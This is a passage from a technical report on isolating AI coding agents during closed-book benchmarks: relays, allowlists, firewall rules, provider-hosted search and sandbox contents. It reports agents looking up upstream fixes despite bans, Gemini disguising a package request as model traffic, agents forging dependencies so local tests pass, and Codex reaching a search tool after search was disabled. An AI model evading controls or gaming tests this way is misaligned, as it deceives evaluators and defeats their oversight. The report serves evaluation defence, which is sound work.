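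The CodeArts Model Team (2026) describes a narrower check for testing its own coding models in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. The team bans web-fetching tools and two commands that display a project's version history. It disables the two commands where the harness allows it. Otherwise, it searches the trajectory after the run and counts the run as a failure if either command appears.

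What an evaluator does with a flagged run affects the score:

- **Counting it as a failure** penalizes the model for tasks it could have solved honestly. In the SWE-Bench Pro recheck, failing every task with a copied solution would have put the model's score about 32 points too low, because it could solve most of them without GitHub.
- **Leaving it out** changes the mix of tasks. The score is too high if agents look things up mainly on the hard ones.
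- **Running it again** avoids the first problem and is practical when violations are rare, as in the SAT study. At the 71% lookup rate that Liu and Han found for DeepSeek and Qwen models, it would take more than three attempts per task on average to get one clean run. Some tasks might never produce one.

An audit also depends on how much the trajectory records. Le and colleagues noticed that their Claude Code runs took far longer than the commands in them should have. In their model proxy's logs, they found a second stream of requests, which Claude Code was sending to a smaller model to check each command for safety. The proxy wasn't set up to forward these requests, so each one timed out after about two minutes. None of this traffic appeared in the agent's transcript. It didn't threaten the validity of the answers, but it shows that a clean transcript doesn't prove that no other connections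 took place. A program that downloads something without printing a message could also go unrecorded.

### Judging the command or the connection

Most of these controls rely on a description of what the agent does, which can be incomplete. A command filter checks the text of a command before it runs, and an audit checks the record left behind. A network-layer control acts on the connection itself. Whether a download starts from a search tool, a shell command or a line in a test file, the request has to leave the sandbox, and the control can block it there without information about what the agent was trying to do.

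For a closed-book test, leaving a site off an allowlist is much less dangerous than leaving one off a blocklist. If a blocklist omits a site that contains the answer, the agent can retrieve it, and the score rises with no sign of a problem. When an allowlist omits a server that the agent legitimately needs, an installation fails with an error message, so the evaluator can find the mistake and fix it.

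Dhuri's gate acted on actual requests and stopped all 11 forbidden ones, but Dhuri points out that it worked because the forbidden routes could be listed in advance. That was easy for a mock service with a few known routes, but nobody could list every page on the internet that might contain a bug fix. For the rest of the internet, the experiment relied on an allowlist that let the agents' containers reach only the model provider and the mock service. Dhuri had also turned off the web tools in Gemini CLI, a fourth agent used in another part of the study, and notes that this made no practical difference because the agent had no web access anyway.

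### What the weaker controls are good for

The weaker controls are easier to set up. A ban in the prompt takes one sentence and disabling a tool takes one setting, while network isolation takes some engineering. These controls may be enough for a quick comparison in which a few lookups wouldn't change the conclusion.

They also keep the network available for legitimate work, which matters for tasks that need a live service or an unpredictable set of packages. The SAT study suggests this need may be smaller than evaluators expect. During the pilot runs, Green and colleagues noticed that agents kept trying to use common command-line programs that weren't installed, so they added these to the container before the main experiment. That may partly explain why no agent tried to install anything in any of the 567 runs. An evaluator who can prepare the environment this way loses little by closing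 the network.

The CodeArts team acknowledges that bug reports sometimes link to images or discussions that help explain the problem, and that its agents can't open them. It accepts this because it considers the risk of leaked answers more serious. Agents under network isolation can't open these links either, so they lose the same information unless the evaluator copies it into the task.

An open network with a prompt ban also allows a more direct test than a closed one of whether a model follows the rule when it could break it. ProgramBench's comparison runs are informative for this reason, even though their scores would be a poor measure of programming skill. A network block that logs refused connections, as Dhuri's gate did, provides some of the same information, but an agent may behave differently once it notices the block. In a few of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode listed the programs running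 in its container, and the list could reveal that a gate was on.

Several of these controls remain useful inside a closed sandbox. Telling the agent that it has no internet access keeps it from attempting downloads that would fail, and rules about version history and other copies of the project cover answers that are already on the machine. The evaluator still has to switch off any provider-hosted search.

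## Building a sandbox with one way out

A network-layer control blocks the agent's programs from connecting to anything except the model. Evaluators build this control from standard features of operating systems and container software. Their designs differ mainly in where the harness runs and which component holds the API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to the model provider.

### How a connection leaves a sandbox

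Suppose an agent's command tries to download the upstream fix from a code host. The program first sends the host's name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). It then has the operating system open a connection to that address. The operating system checks its routing table, which lists ranges of addresses and the network interface to use for each. A public internet address usually matches none of the specific entries, so the traffic takes the default route, the entry for everything else. If there is a firewall, it passes or blocks the traffic according to its rules.

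One way an evaluator can block internet access is to use a Linux network namespace, a separate set of interfaces, routes and firewall rules. A container normally has its own namespace. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, which lets programs inside it communicate with each other. It has no default route, so those programs can't contact the internet even if they already have an address.

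If the sandbox has to reach a relay in another container, the evaluator can put both containers on an internal container network, which connects them to each other but not to the internet. The relay also joins a second network that has a route to the internet. The sandbox's requests can then reach the internet only if the relay program forwards them.

A default-deny firewall blocks all traffic except what its rules permit. It is essential when the sandbox has a route to the internet, for example because the harness connects directly to the model provider. It is also useful on an internal network, because some container software leaves the host machine reachable from there. The rules have to cover both IPv4 and IPv6, or a program can connect over the one they leave out.

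A program can connect to a numerical address without a name lookup, so blocking lookups alone does not isolate a sandbox. Leaving the resolver on in an otherwise closed sandbox also leaves a small connection to the outside, because the resolver passes queries to outside servers and returns their answers. If only one destination is permitted, the evaluator can turn the resolver off and write that destination's address into the sandbox's hosts file, a local list of names and addresses.

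### Why a proxy variable is not a restriction

A common way to send an agent's web traffic through a proxy is to set the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` to the proxy's address. Environment variables are named settings that a program can read when it starts. Programs use these two by convention, and the operating system doesn't force them to.

*Sandbox Network Isolation*, a page in the documentation for Hawk, a platform from the AI evaluator METR, lists several programs that don't follow the convention. Java clients and the remote-login program `ssh` ignore the variables. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, reads them only in recent versions.

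If a program ignores the proxy variables and the sandbox has an open route, its connection goes straight to the destination and bypasses the proxy's allowlist. In Hawk, when the proxy is in use, the sandbox has no other route to the allowed sites, so a Java client that ignores the variables can't reach even those. That may break a legitimate task, but it doesn't let the model retrieve an answer. The variables only tell cooperative programs where the proxy is, so routes and firewall rules have to enforce the restriction.

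The same applies to the setting that controls where a harness sends its model requests. Pointing Claude Code at a relay does not stop the other programs in the sandbox from connecting elsewhere.

### The agent loop outside the sandbox

Hawk keeps model requests out of the sandbox. A trusted process called the runner keeps the conversation and sends each request to METR's own gateway, authenticating with a short-lived access token. The provider's key stays on the gateway's side, so the runner never has it. Only the commands in the model's replies run in the sandbox.

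The runner starts them there through the management interface of Kubernetes, the software that runs Hawk's containers. This interface is separate from the sandbox's network, so the runner can still execute commands and copy files when the sandbox has no network. By default, a sandbox can reach the cluster's DNS server and the other containers that belong to the same attempt at a task. The setting `network_mode: none` removes those connections too. Hawk also blocks traffic to other attempts' containers and to its cloud provider's internal credential services, whatever the task's settings.

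The sandbox contains neither a key nor the gateway's address, so the agent has little to misuse. However, the runner's own network is open, so the evaluator still has to keep search tools out of the runner.

This layout suits harnesses that can run their loop in one place and their commands in another. Claude Code and Codex normally run commands on the machine where they are installed, so evaluators who want to test them unmodified usually put the whole harness in the sandbox.

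### The harness inside, with a local port

Inspect supports such harnesses with a sandbox bridge, which UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* documents. The evaluator configures the harness to send its model API requests to port 13131 on localhost. A small proxy inside the sandbox listens there and relays each request to Inspect, which runs outside. Inspect calls the provider and returns the reply through the proxy. The harness needs only the loopback interface, which exists even in a network namespace without a route out.

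Inspect holds the real key. The bridge discards any credentials in the harness's requests, so the harness can run with a placeholder.

Because Inspect makes a new request instead of forwarding the original, it also determines which model answers. If the harness asks for a model name that the evaluator hasn't assigned, the request goes to the model under test. That includes Claude Code's background calls to a smaller model.

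By default, the bridge ignores the harness's settings for temperature, reasoning effort and maximum reply length, because they may be intended for a different model. An evaluator who wants to reproduce a commercial agent as its users experience it should check these settings or turn on the option that forwards them.

Inspect has a similarly named function, `agent_bridge()`, that offers no isolation. It runs the agent and its tools inside the Inspect process, with access to the host's network and files. UK AISI warns against using it with adversarial models.

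### One allowed hostname

Another option is to let the harness contact the provider directly and block every other destination. In Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks in containers, the task's configuration file sets the mode to `allowlist` and names the permitted hosts (Harbor, *Network Policy*). Dan and colleagues used Harbor to run SWE-Bench Pro V2 and allowed only the model endpoint's hostname.

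Here, the harness looks up the provider's hostname and opens an encrypted connection, which the network filter allows because of its destination. The provider checks the key in the request and returns the model's reply. Because the harness must authenticate to the provider, the sandbox normally contains a working key, which the agent's commands may be able to read. The evaluator can limit the damage from a leaked key by allowing connections to a gateway instead of the provider and giving the harness a token that works only at the gateway.

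The lock blocked all the contact with code hosts that Dan and colleagues had seen when the network was open. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model endpoint, and the lock blocked that too. Some agents that couldn't download a dependency made a fake one. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling also forged a package version. The forgeries passed the tests in the agents' own sandboxes but failed when the researchers applied each patch to a fresh container, where SWE-Bench Pro V2 now scores it.

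A hostname rule is less precise than it looks, because network traffic goes to numerical addresses. Some filters look up the addresses of permitted hosts in advance and then check only the addresses, so they can't distinguish websites that share one. Beam, one of the cloud services that Harbor can use, works this way. Other filters, including Vercel's, read the server name that a program sends, usually unencrypted, when it opens an encrypted connection. Vercel's filter refuses unencrypted requests even to permitted hosts.

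In both cases, the traffic that follows is encrypted, so the filter can determine where the connection goes and how much data it carries, but not which API function the harness calls, what it sends or what comes back. Entries in Harbor's allowlist can't specify a port or a path. A rule that permits the model endpoint therefore permits everything the provider offers at that hostname, which may include file storage and web search.

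### A relay that adds the key

A control can read the requests only if it is one end of the encrypted connection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents that puts a relay in this position. The harness runs in a container with no direct route out. It sends its model request to the relay over a private network, without a usable API key. The relay adds the key, opens its own connection to the provider and returns the reply.

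By default, SplitBench's relay forwards only requests for model output, so the harness can't use the provider's storage or hosted tools. A relay can also inspect the content of each request and block a search tool by name.

If a task needs other sites, SplitBench adds a separate egress proxy. The proxy rejects connections if a permitted name resolves to an internal address or if the stated server name doesn't match the permitted host. Like other hostname filters, it can check the destination but not the content. The relay and the egress proxy run in separate containers. The evaluator installs additional firewall rules on the host to stop both from reaching the host or private addresses, even if an agent compromises them.

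In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) use agents to build simple prediction models to compare with published deep-learning results. The agents' container has no network. Its only channel to the outside is a Unix socket, a file-like connection point through which two programs on the same machine exchange data. A relay on the host reads requests from the socket, adds the API key and forwards them to only three functions of Anthropic's API: generating a reply, counting tokens (the units in which models process text) and checking that the connection works.

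Ellington and colleagues point out a weakness in their design. The prediction script the agent writes runs under the same user account as the agent, so the script could also open the socket and query the model. The relay would apply the same restrictions and log the request, but the script's predictions might then come from the model rather than the training data. Running the script in a separate container would prevent this.

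*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) uses a simpler setup for 18 problems from mathematical modeling contests. It disables the containers' internet access and routes model traffic through a local retry proxy, which resends failed requests. Retrying doesn't restrict what passes through, so this proxy provides isolation only if the sandbox has no other route out and the proxy has a fixed destination. Outside operators ran the two best-performing entries, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an allowlist that contained only the model gateway. In both setups, the agent programs had to be in the container image already because the agent couldn't install anything during the run.

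| Design | Where the harness runs | The sandbox's way to the model | Who holds the key | What the control can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hawk | Outside | None needed | Gateway | Whole request |
| UK AISI's sandbox bridge | Inside | Local port | Inspect | Whole request |
| Dan and colleagues' hostname lock | Inside | One permitted hostname | Normally the harness | Destination |
| Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench | Inside | Relay on a private network | Relay | Whole request |
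| Ellington and colleagues' container | Inside | Unix socket to a relay | Relay on the host | Whole request |

A hostname lock takes the least work, because the harness connects as it would on an ordinary computer. For a closed-book test, though, a bridge or relay is better if the evaluator can set one up, because it keeps the key away from the agent and lets the evaluator check the harness's requests to the provider.

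### Different rules for setup, work and grading

An agent's sandbox may need the internet before the agent starts, for instance to install a harness such as Claude Code. Harbor therefore lets the evaluator set a separate network policy for each phase of a run. The `[environment]` section of the configuration file sets the baseline policy, which applies while Harbor installs the harness. The `[agent]` section overrides the baseline while the agent works, and the `[verifier]` section overrides it while the tests run.

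For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues leave the network open during setup, restrict it to the model endpoint while the agent works, and reopen it for the tests because 32 of the 642 tasks download dependencies during testing. The agent has stopped by then and can't look anything up, but its code runs during the tests and could in principle use the open connection. SplitBench avoids this by running the tests without a network, which requires all the dependencies to be in place beforehand.

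Some services that can run Harbor's containers can't enforce these policies. According to Harbor, 17 services can cut off the network completely, 12 can enforce an allowlist and 10 can change the policy during a run, in some cases only for tasks with a single container. A service without an allowlist can still host a sandbox that needs no network, as in Hawk. A service that supports an allowlist but can't switch policies could also work if the harness is installed beforehand and the allowlist applies from the start.

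If a task requests a network policy that the chosen service doesn't support, Harbor rejects the run instead of using a weaker policy. A silent fallback would cause a score obtained with open network access to be labeled as closed-network. Harbor also blocks all network access when the allowlist is empty.

The evaluator also has to handle failures when switching policies. On a service called TensorLake, the switch fails if a permitted hostname can't be found, and the previous policy stays in force. If that was the open policy used during setup, the evaluator has to make sure the agent doesn't start.

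Hawk has a similar safeguard. At its `standard` level, each task's files determine what the sandbox can reach. At the `strict` level, the evaluator's list takes precedence, and if that list is empty, Hawk rejects any task that requests internet access. This is useful when the tasks come from many authors, since a carelessly written file would otherwise give its task network access.

On a local machine, Harbor enforces an allowlist with a Docker sidecar, a helper container that applies rules in nftables, the Linux kernel's packet filter. Some of these rules check whether a packet is addressed to the machine itself, which requires the kernel option `CONFIG_NFT_FIB_INET`. The Linux virtual machine inside Docker Desktop for macOS may lack this option. If Harbor can read the kernel settings and sees that the option is missing, it rejects the restricted modes before the run. If it can't read them,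 the packet filter rejects the rules and the sidecar fails to start. In both cases, the evaluator gets an error and can switch to a Linux machine or a Docker runtime that has the option.

### Other operating systems

Container networks are little help if the agent has to work in a full macOS or Windows desktop. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, needs such desktops because its agents operate a running application and then write a program that behaves the same way. Its benchmark has 50 tasks for each of five platforms, and the network controls differ by platform.

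- **Ubuntu:** Firewall rules apply to the agent's user account. They permit loopback and the model endpoint's address and port, and reject all other traffic in both IPv4 and IPv6. An agent that gained the rights of another account would no longer be subject to them.
- **macOS:** The system's packet filter, `pf`, blocks traffic for the whole machine by default. The exceptions are loopback, a model proxy, DNS and the remote-login connection that the evaluators use to control the machine. The proxy holds the real key.
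- **Windows:** The firewall blocks outgoing connections by default, with temporary exceptions for the model endpoint and, where necessary, DNS servers. After the run, the software restores the previous settings and checks them. If it can't restore them, the run doesn't count.
- **Web:** The agent works in a Linux network namespace with no route out. Unix sockets connect it to two relays, one for the model and one for the website it has to recreate. While the agent's finished website is being built, even these are absent.

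On all four platforms, a run stops if the software can't set up the restriction. The web design depends least on a correct list of rules, because it has no route that a missing rule could leave open. The Ubuntu design is convenient on a shared machine, but its protection is only as strong as the separation between user accounts.

On the fifth platform, Android, the agent builds its app with dependencies stored on the machine, and the evaluators remove the real keys from its environment. The current release doesn't verify that a packet filter is in place, and *RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that these measures aren't hard network isolation. A fifth of the benchmark's tasks therefore have weaker protection against lookups than the rest, which matters when comparing scores across platforms.

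### How each permitted service widens the reach

Evaluators often want to permit one more site, usually a package server. The example configuration in Harbor's documentation allows the agent to reach both the Python package index and OpenAI's API. That may be reasonable for many tasks, but in a closed-book test it lets the agent download releases of the project that already contain the fix.

One service can require several hostnames. METR notes that downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face requires at least two hosts besides the main one. Allowing a host also allows everything on it, including material that other people uploaded. If the host is a package mirror that fetches packages on request, the sandbox can also obtain files from servers that aren't on the allowlist.

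A service that accepts uploads can also carry a solution from one run to another. Houlamy and colleagues treat this misuse as something SplitBench can't prevent, since a rule about which destinations an agent can reach doesn't control what it does there. According to an incident report they cite, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 got past the network controls through a service they were permitted to reach.

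Hawk's egress proxy can limit this access. Hawk installs a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy, which lets the proxy decrypt their web requests. For most permitted hosts, it accepts only request types meant for reading, so an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. This helps keep data in the sandbox, although METR warns that even a read request can carry information out in its address. It helps much less with a closed-book test, which requires limiting what the agent can read.

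The proxy can also allow only particular paths on a host, such as one organization's projects, which reduces what the agent can look up. But someone has to write those rules for every task and check what each path contains. If the agent needs only a known set of packages, installing them in advance is simpler and leaves the model as the only permitted destination.

### A minimal configuration

The pseudocode below sets up a closed-network run for a harness that works inside the sandbox. It follows SplitBench's layout, with a relay on an internal network, and takes its separate phases from Harbor. Names in capitals stand for values the evaluator supplies.

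```text
# 1. Setup: network open, agent not running
image = build(harness, task_files, dependencies)

# 2. Work: the relay is the only way out
network inside:   internal, no default route
network outside:  default route to the internet

relay:
    networks:      inside, outside
    secret:        REAL_MODEL_KEY
    listen:        RELAY_ADDRESS, port 8080
    accept:        model inference, token counting
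    forward_to:    MODEL_HOST, port 443
    otherwise:     refuse and log

sandbox:
    image:         image
    networks:      inside
    user:          unprivileged
    resolver:      none
    hosts_file:    "relay" -> RELAY_ADDRESS
    model_address: "relay", port 8080
    model_key:     "placeholder"

host_firewall:     # IPv4 and IPv6
    sandbox:       allow RELAY_ADDRESS, port 8080
                   deny everything else
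    relay:         allow replies to the sandbox
                   allow DNS_SERVER for lookups
                   allow MODEL_HOST, port 443
                   deny everything else

if any rule failed to load:      abort
if any isolation probe failed:   abort

run harness in sandbox
patch = save_changes(sandbox)
destroy sandbox

# 3. Grading: fresh container, no network
run_tests(image, patch)
```

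The firewall should run on the host, where the agent's commands can't change it. The relay needs a DNS resolver because the provider's addresses may change, but the sandbox doesn't need one because the relay's address is fixed. If an agent's program ignores the configured model address and tries to connect to a code-hosting site, the connection fails because the internal network has no route to the site and the firewall has no rule allowing the connection.

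The placeholder key is needed because many harnesses won't start without a key. The relay replaces it with the real one, but should do this only for the listed functions. METR's stated reason for such limits in its own proxy is that a permitted page that repeats a request's headers in its reply would reveal the real key to the agent.

The list of accepted functions may need adjusting for each harness. Ellington and colleagues also had to permit a connectivity check. A harness whose background calls fail may slow down without reporting an error. The evaluator can find such problems by checking the relay's log of refused requests and deciding whether the agent needs each one.

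## What the model API can let in

A sandbox that can reach only the model API may still let an agent look things up through provider-hosted tools such as web search. The firewall doesn't stop this, because the sandbox contacts only its one permitted address.

### Where a tool runs

A harness lists the available tools in each request to the model. For an ordinary tool, known as a function tool, the request includes only a description of its name, purpose and arguments. When the model calls the tool, the harness runs the resulting command in the sandbox, where the firewall blocks any attempt to download an upstream fix.

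With a provider-hosted search tool, the provider runs the search while the model is generating its reply and adds the results to the model's context. The harness doesn't run anything, and the model may have read the upstream fix before the sandbox receives any response.

Symfony's *OpenAI Server Tools*, part of the documentation for a web-programming framework, lists web search, file search, a code interpreter, image generation and hosted MCP among the tools that run on OpenAI's servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. With hosted MCP, the provider contacts a tool server elsewhere on the internet, which can return whatever its operator built it to. File search covers uploaded documents, possibly including some from an earlier run. The code interpreter runs code on a second computer, whose connections the evaluator's firewall can't control.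 Some providers also offer web fetch, which opens a page at a known address, so a model that remembers where a project is hosted wouldn't need to search for it.

Some search tools can work without live internet access, but they still don't belong in a closed-book test. OpenAI's search tool has an option called `external_web_access`, and turning it off limits the search to cached or indexed results, according to tidyverse's documentation for an R package that supports the tool. ChatGPT's "offline web search" also uses web content that OpenAI has indexed and cached. Such an index could easily include a bug fix that has been public for a year.

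### Defaults that leave search on

According to OpenAI, search is available in its Responses API only if the request declares it, and the model then decides whether to use it. But an agent's harness writes the agent's requests, so the harness's defaults determine whether search is available.

Codex has separate settings for its commands' network access and for web search. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a default in which commands had no network access but web search was on, using an index that OpenAI maintains. If the user gave Codex full access to the machine, search switched to live results by default.

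An evaluator who runs Codex in a container could easily leave live web search on by mistake. Codex's own sandbox may not work in a container, in which case OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with full access. If the evaluator does this without changing the search setting, Codex will have live web search even though the container's network is closed. Setting `web_search = "disabled"` turns off the native search tool.

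Inspect's sandbox bridge withholds provider-hosted search by default, but a package built on the bridge can re-enable it. UK AISI warns that most agents in Inspect SWE, the package that runs harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex under Inspect, do this. The evaluator can remove the tool with the `disallowed_tools` option. The value is `"WebSearch"` for Claude Code (Meridian Labs, *Claude Code*) and `"web_search"` for Codex (Meridian Labs), so a setting copied from one harness to the other may have no effect.

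Even a correct harness setting applies only to requests the harness sends. By default, any process in the sandbox can call Inspect's bridge, so a script the agent writes could send its own request that declares a search tool. The relay has to enforce the restriction, because every request passes through it.

### What a relay has to check

UK AISI documents in detail which parts of a request Inspect's sandbox bridge accepts. Most of the bridge's rules would suit any relay used for a closed-book test.

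The list of tools matters most. The bridge withholds web search, web fetch, code execution and remote MCP servers unless the evaluator grants them. It always accepts function tools, because the harness runs those inside the sandbox and they give the agent no new access. If the evaluator grants search, the agent can't widen it by supplying its own list of permitted sites. It can only request tighter limits, such as fewer searches.

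The bridge logs a warning whenever it withholds a tool. Without that warning, the record of a run with no searches would look the same whether the model chose not to search or had no search tool. An evaluator comparing how often models look things up could then mistake a missing tool for good behavior.

Attachments can also bring in outside information. Some APIs let a request refer to an image or document by its web address, and software outside the sandbox then downloads the file. An agent could use this to have the model read a document that the sandbox can't reach. The bridge therefore accepts an attachment only if the request contains the file's data, and rejects web addresses and paths to files on the host machine.

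HTTP headers, the labeled lines of settings sent with a web request, need checking because they can switch features on. For example, `anthropic-beta` enables features that Anthropic is still testing, some of which might be newer than the relay's rules. The bridge drops every header except the one that lists the compression formats the harness can read. The evaluator can permit others but has to list the exact values the agent may send.

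Conversations stored with the provider are another problem. In the Responses API, a request can continue an earlier exchange by giving its identifier in the `previous_response_id` field. A relay would then receive the new message but not the earlier text, which the model is also given and which might have come from another run. The bridge rejects such requests, so the harness has to send the whole conversation each time.

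The relay must also check the model's name. Some OpenAI models always search, even when the request includes no search tool, so a filter that checks only the list of tools would miss them. The agent could also get help from a stronger model by requesting it by name. The bridge prevents both by sending requests for unassigned names to the model under test, and it records the name the agent requested. UK AISI also advises against giving the agent a name that would let it call the model grading its work.

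Evaluators can undo these protections by adding their own tools. Inspect can run a tool on the host and offer it to the agent through the bridge, and the agent can use it even if the sandbox has no network. If that tool searches the web, the test is no longer closed-book. Inspect's approval policies don't stop provider-hosted search, because they review the tool calls the agent will run, not the searches the provider runs.

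### Two requests, one difference

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a library that reads dates. Its harness sends the relay this request in the Responses API format. Names in capitals stand for longer values.

```json
{
  "model": "MODEL_UNDER_TEST",
  "input": "BUG_REPORT_AND_WORK_SO_FAR",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "shell",
      "description": "Run a command in the sandbox",
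      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["command"]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The only tool in the request is an ordinary function, so the relay adds the API key and forwards the request. The model might reply with a command that searches the project for the code that reads dates. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output back in its next request.

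The second request is identical except for one more entry in the list of tools:

```json
{"type": "web_search"}
```

Inspect's bridge removes this entry, logs a warning and sends the rest to the provider. The model can still use the command line but has no search tool, so it continues as in the first case.

A relay could instead refuse the whole request. The evaluator would notice the problem immediately, but a harness that declares search in every request would stop working. Removing the entry keeps the harness running, and the evaluator learns of the removal from the warning.

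With no relay and only a hostname lock, both requests would reach the provider unchanged. The second would let the model search for the library's name and the error message, find the upstream fix and reply with a command that applies it. That command needs no internet access, so it would work in the closed sandbox.

### Forwarding only inference

By default, SplitBench's relay forwards only inference requests, meaning requests for model output. One of the two reasons Houlamy and colleagues give is to keep out hosted tools such as web search and code execution, whose traffic never passes through SplitBench's egress proxy.

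The other is file storage on an account that several runs share. One agent could leave a working patch there and another could download it, even if their sandboxes were separate.

A limit on functions alone cannot stop web search, because a search tool is declared inside an inference request. The relay also has to check the contents of the request. A relay for a closed-book test should therefore have both SplitBench's limit on functions and Inspect's rules on contents.

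An evaluator can turn hosted tools back on in SplitBench, but Houlamy and colleagues caution that the network policy won't cover them. For example, if a task allows the sandbox to reach only a package server, that rule doesn't limit which pages the provider's search can return.

Turning search off may reduce the number of tasks an agent passes, but there was no sign of a large drop when Houlamy and colleagues tested two agents on 180 tasks. Each agent attempted the tasks twice under the original benchmarks and twice under SplitBench, where web search was off and the network was more restricted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks under the original setup, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times under the original setup, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The grading changed too, and the agents attempted every task afresh, so the small differences can't be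 attributed to search.

SplitBench's relay also logs every model request, and the agent can't alter the log. The harness's transcript is less reliable because the agent's environment produces it. If an evaluator later suspects that search was on, they can check the relay's log to find out whether any request included search.

### Search through Codex Apps

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) shows how search can remain available after an evaluator has turned it off. Rodionov tested how different instructions and control programs affect a Codex agent as it played visual puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, navigated labyrinths in AGI Maze and completed command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

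Rodionov had let the agent's container reach the internet only through a proxy that permitted the domains needed for the model service. Codex's search setting was `"disabled"`. Rodionov had also replaced the task names with random aliases, partly so that the agent couldn't look up a game by its public name.

The setting turned off Codex's native search tool but not `search_service.web_run`, a second search tool offered through Codex Apps, which connects Codex to outside services. The agent could use this tool to retrieve web content despite the network restrictions.

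Rodionov found the problem by searching the saved logs for the tool's name. The agent had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task executions, or 0.18%. The table breaks this down by benchmark. A block is one complete pass through a benchmark's tasks with a particular agent, model and reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | Task executions | Executions with an attempted search | Share | Blocks affected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
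| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2,136 | 11 | 0.51% | 2 of 24 |
| AGI Maze | 5,088 | 3 | 0.06% | 2 of 48 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.08% | 1 of 48 |
| Total | 8,424 | 15 | 0.18% | 5 of 120 |

These counts include unsuccessful attempts, so the agent may have obtained something useful fewer times than this. The restriction was also looser for Terminal-Bench because it applied only to the agent's container, and the separate sandbox that holds the task could have its own internet access.

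The 0.18% is a poor estimate of how often Codex searches when it can, because the attempts were clustered. All 11 on Terminal-Bench came from two setups, both using GPT-5.5 with the same instructions, and only from the first of each setup's three runs. If the agent had been equally able and inclined to search in every run, the attempts should have been spread more evenly. Perhaps the tool was available in only some runs, for example because the eight Codex accounts differed, but this is a guess.

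Rodionov excluded all five affected blocks from the averages, whether or not the search had worked. This removed 415 task executions because of 15 search attempts. Rodionov did not replace the excluded blocks because the computing budget was too small for a full rerun, so five of the study's conditions rest on two runs instead of three.

The excluded blocks didn't consistently score higher than the others. In one Terminal-Bench setup, the excluded run scored 82.0%, and the other two scored 79.8% and 80.9%. In the other setup, the excluded run scored 79.8%, and the others scored 79.8% and 87.6%. Leaving it out raised that setup's average from 82.4% to 83.7%, which moved it from just below the rival set of instructions (82.8%) to just above. Rodionov doesn't treat such small differences on Terminal-Bench as an improvement, so the study's conclusions don't depend on this difference.

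It isn't clear how the searches got past the proxy, but a plausible explanation is that Rodionov's calls went to a host that the model service also needed, so the proxy let them through. An April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Config basics* lists an experimental option that sends Apps calls to `api.openai.com`, the same host that serves OpenAI's models through the API. A relay that forwarded only inference would have refused such calls, because the option uses a separate path on that host.

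The documented default settings were not a reliable guide either. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed Apps as off by default. In Rodionov's experiments that September and October, the Apps tool was available in a later version of Codex, even though the configuration set only search and the service tier. Setting `features.apps=false` eventually disabled it.

Evaluators can check which tools the model is offered instead of relying on the names of settings. They should check every request, not just the first, because the April documentation also lists an option that lets Codex discover Apps tools as it works.

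### What happens behind the endpoint

A relay can control what reaches the provider, but the evaluator can't see what the provider does with it. In principle, a closed provider could search the web or look up a stored answer without being asked to. This report has no evidence that any provider does this on ordinary requests, but an evaluator has only the provider's documentation to rely on.

Some interfaces report the searches that a request allowed. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a set of notes from tests of OpenAI's web search, compares two of the company's interfaces. The Responses API returns a `web_search_call` item that can include the sources consulted. In Chat Completions, the search model always searches, but the reply doesn't show the search as a separate step. Evaluators should therefore prefer the Responses API and check every reply for a `web_search_call` item. Asking the model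 how much it searched is less reliable, and the notes treat the model's account separately from the data the API returns.

A gateway between the relay and the provider can also run searches. Anthropic tells operators whose gateways translate its requests into another company's format that the gateway must run any search the model asks for. In some deployments of the Claude Desktop app, administrators can configure a built-in search service that the app uses instead of the provider's search. Microsoft's Azure service sends web searches to Bing. So even an evaluator who trusts the model's developer needs to know which company operates the endpoint and which other services handle its requests.

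An evaluator can test for undeclared search by asking the model, with no tools enabled, about something that first appeared online after the model's release. A correct answer too specific to guess would be strong evidence that the model had outside information. An incorrect answer doesn't rule out search, because the provider might search for only some questions.

If the model's weights are available to download, the evaluator can remove this uncertainty by running the model on a machine with no internet connection and connecting the sandbox to that machine. The replies can then draw only on the weights and whatever else is on the evaluator's machines. The serving software still needs checking because it might offer tools or keep conversations from earlier runs, but the evaluator can inspect it and disconnect it from everything else.

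An outside evaluator can run a model locally only if its weights are downloadable. Of the models that Dan and colleagues tested on SWE-Bench Pro V2, that includes the open-weight Inkling but not Claude Opus 5 or Gemini. Large models also need expensive hardware, and a compressed version that fits on a smaller machine may perform worse than the hosted one. An evaluator who tests a closed model has to trust the provider that the API adds no retrieved information, and should publish the exact model name, API function and tool settings so that others can judge what has to be taken on trust.

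## What the sandbox must not contain, and what it must

Even when the model API returns only ordinary replies, an agent can read any answer already stored in the sandbox, so evaluators have to check the sandbox's contents before a run. They also have to add the tools and documents the agent would otherwise have downloaded, because a closed network blocks these along with the answers.

### Fixes in the project's history

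Git keeps every saved version of a project, called a commit, in a hidden directory named `.git`. Resetting the project to the commit before a bug fix changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in `.git`. An agent can list those commits, find the one that mentions the bug and read the fix.

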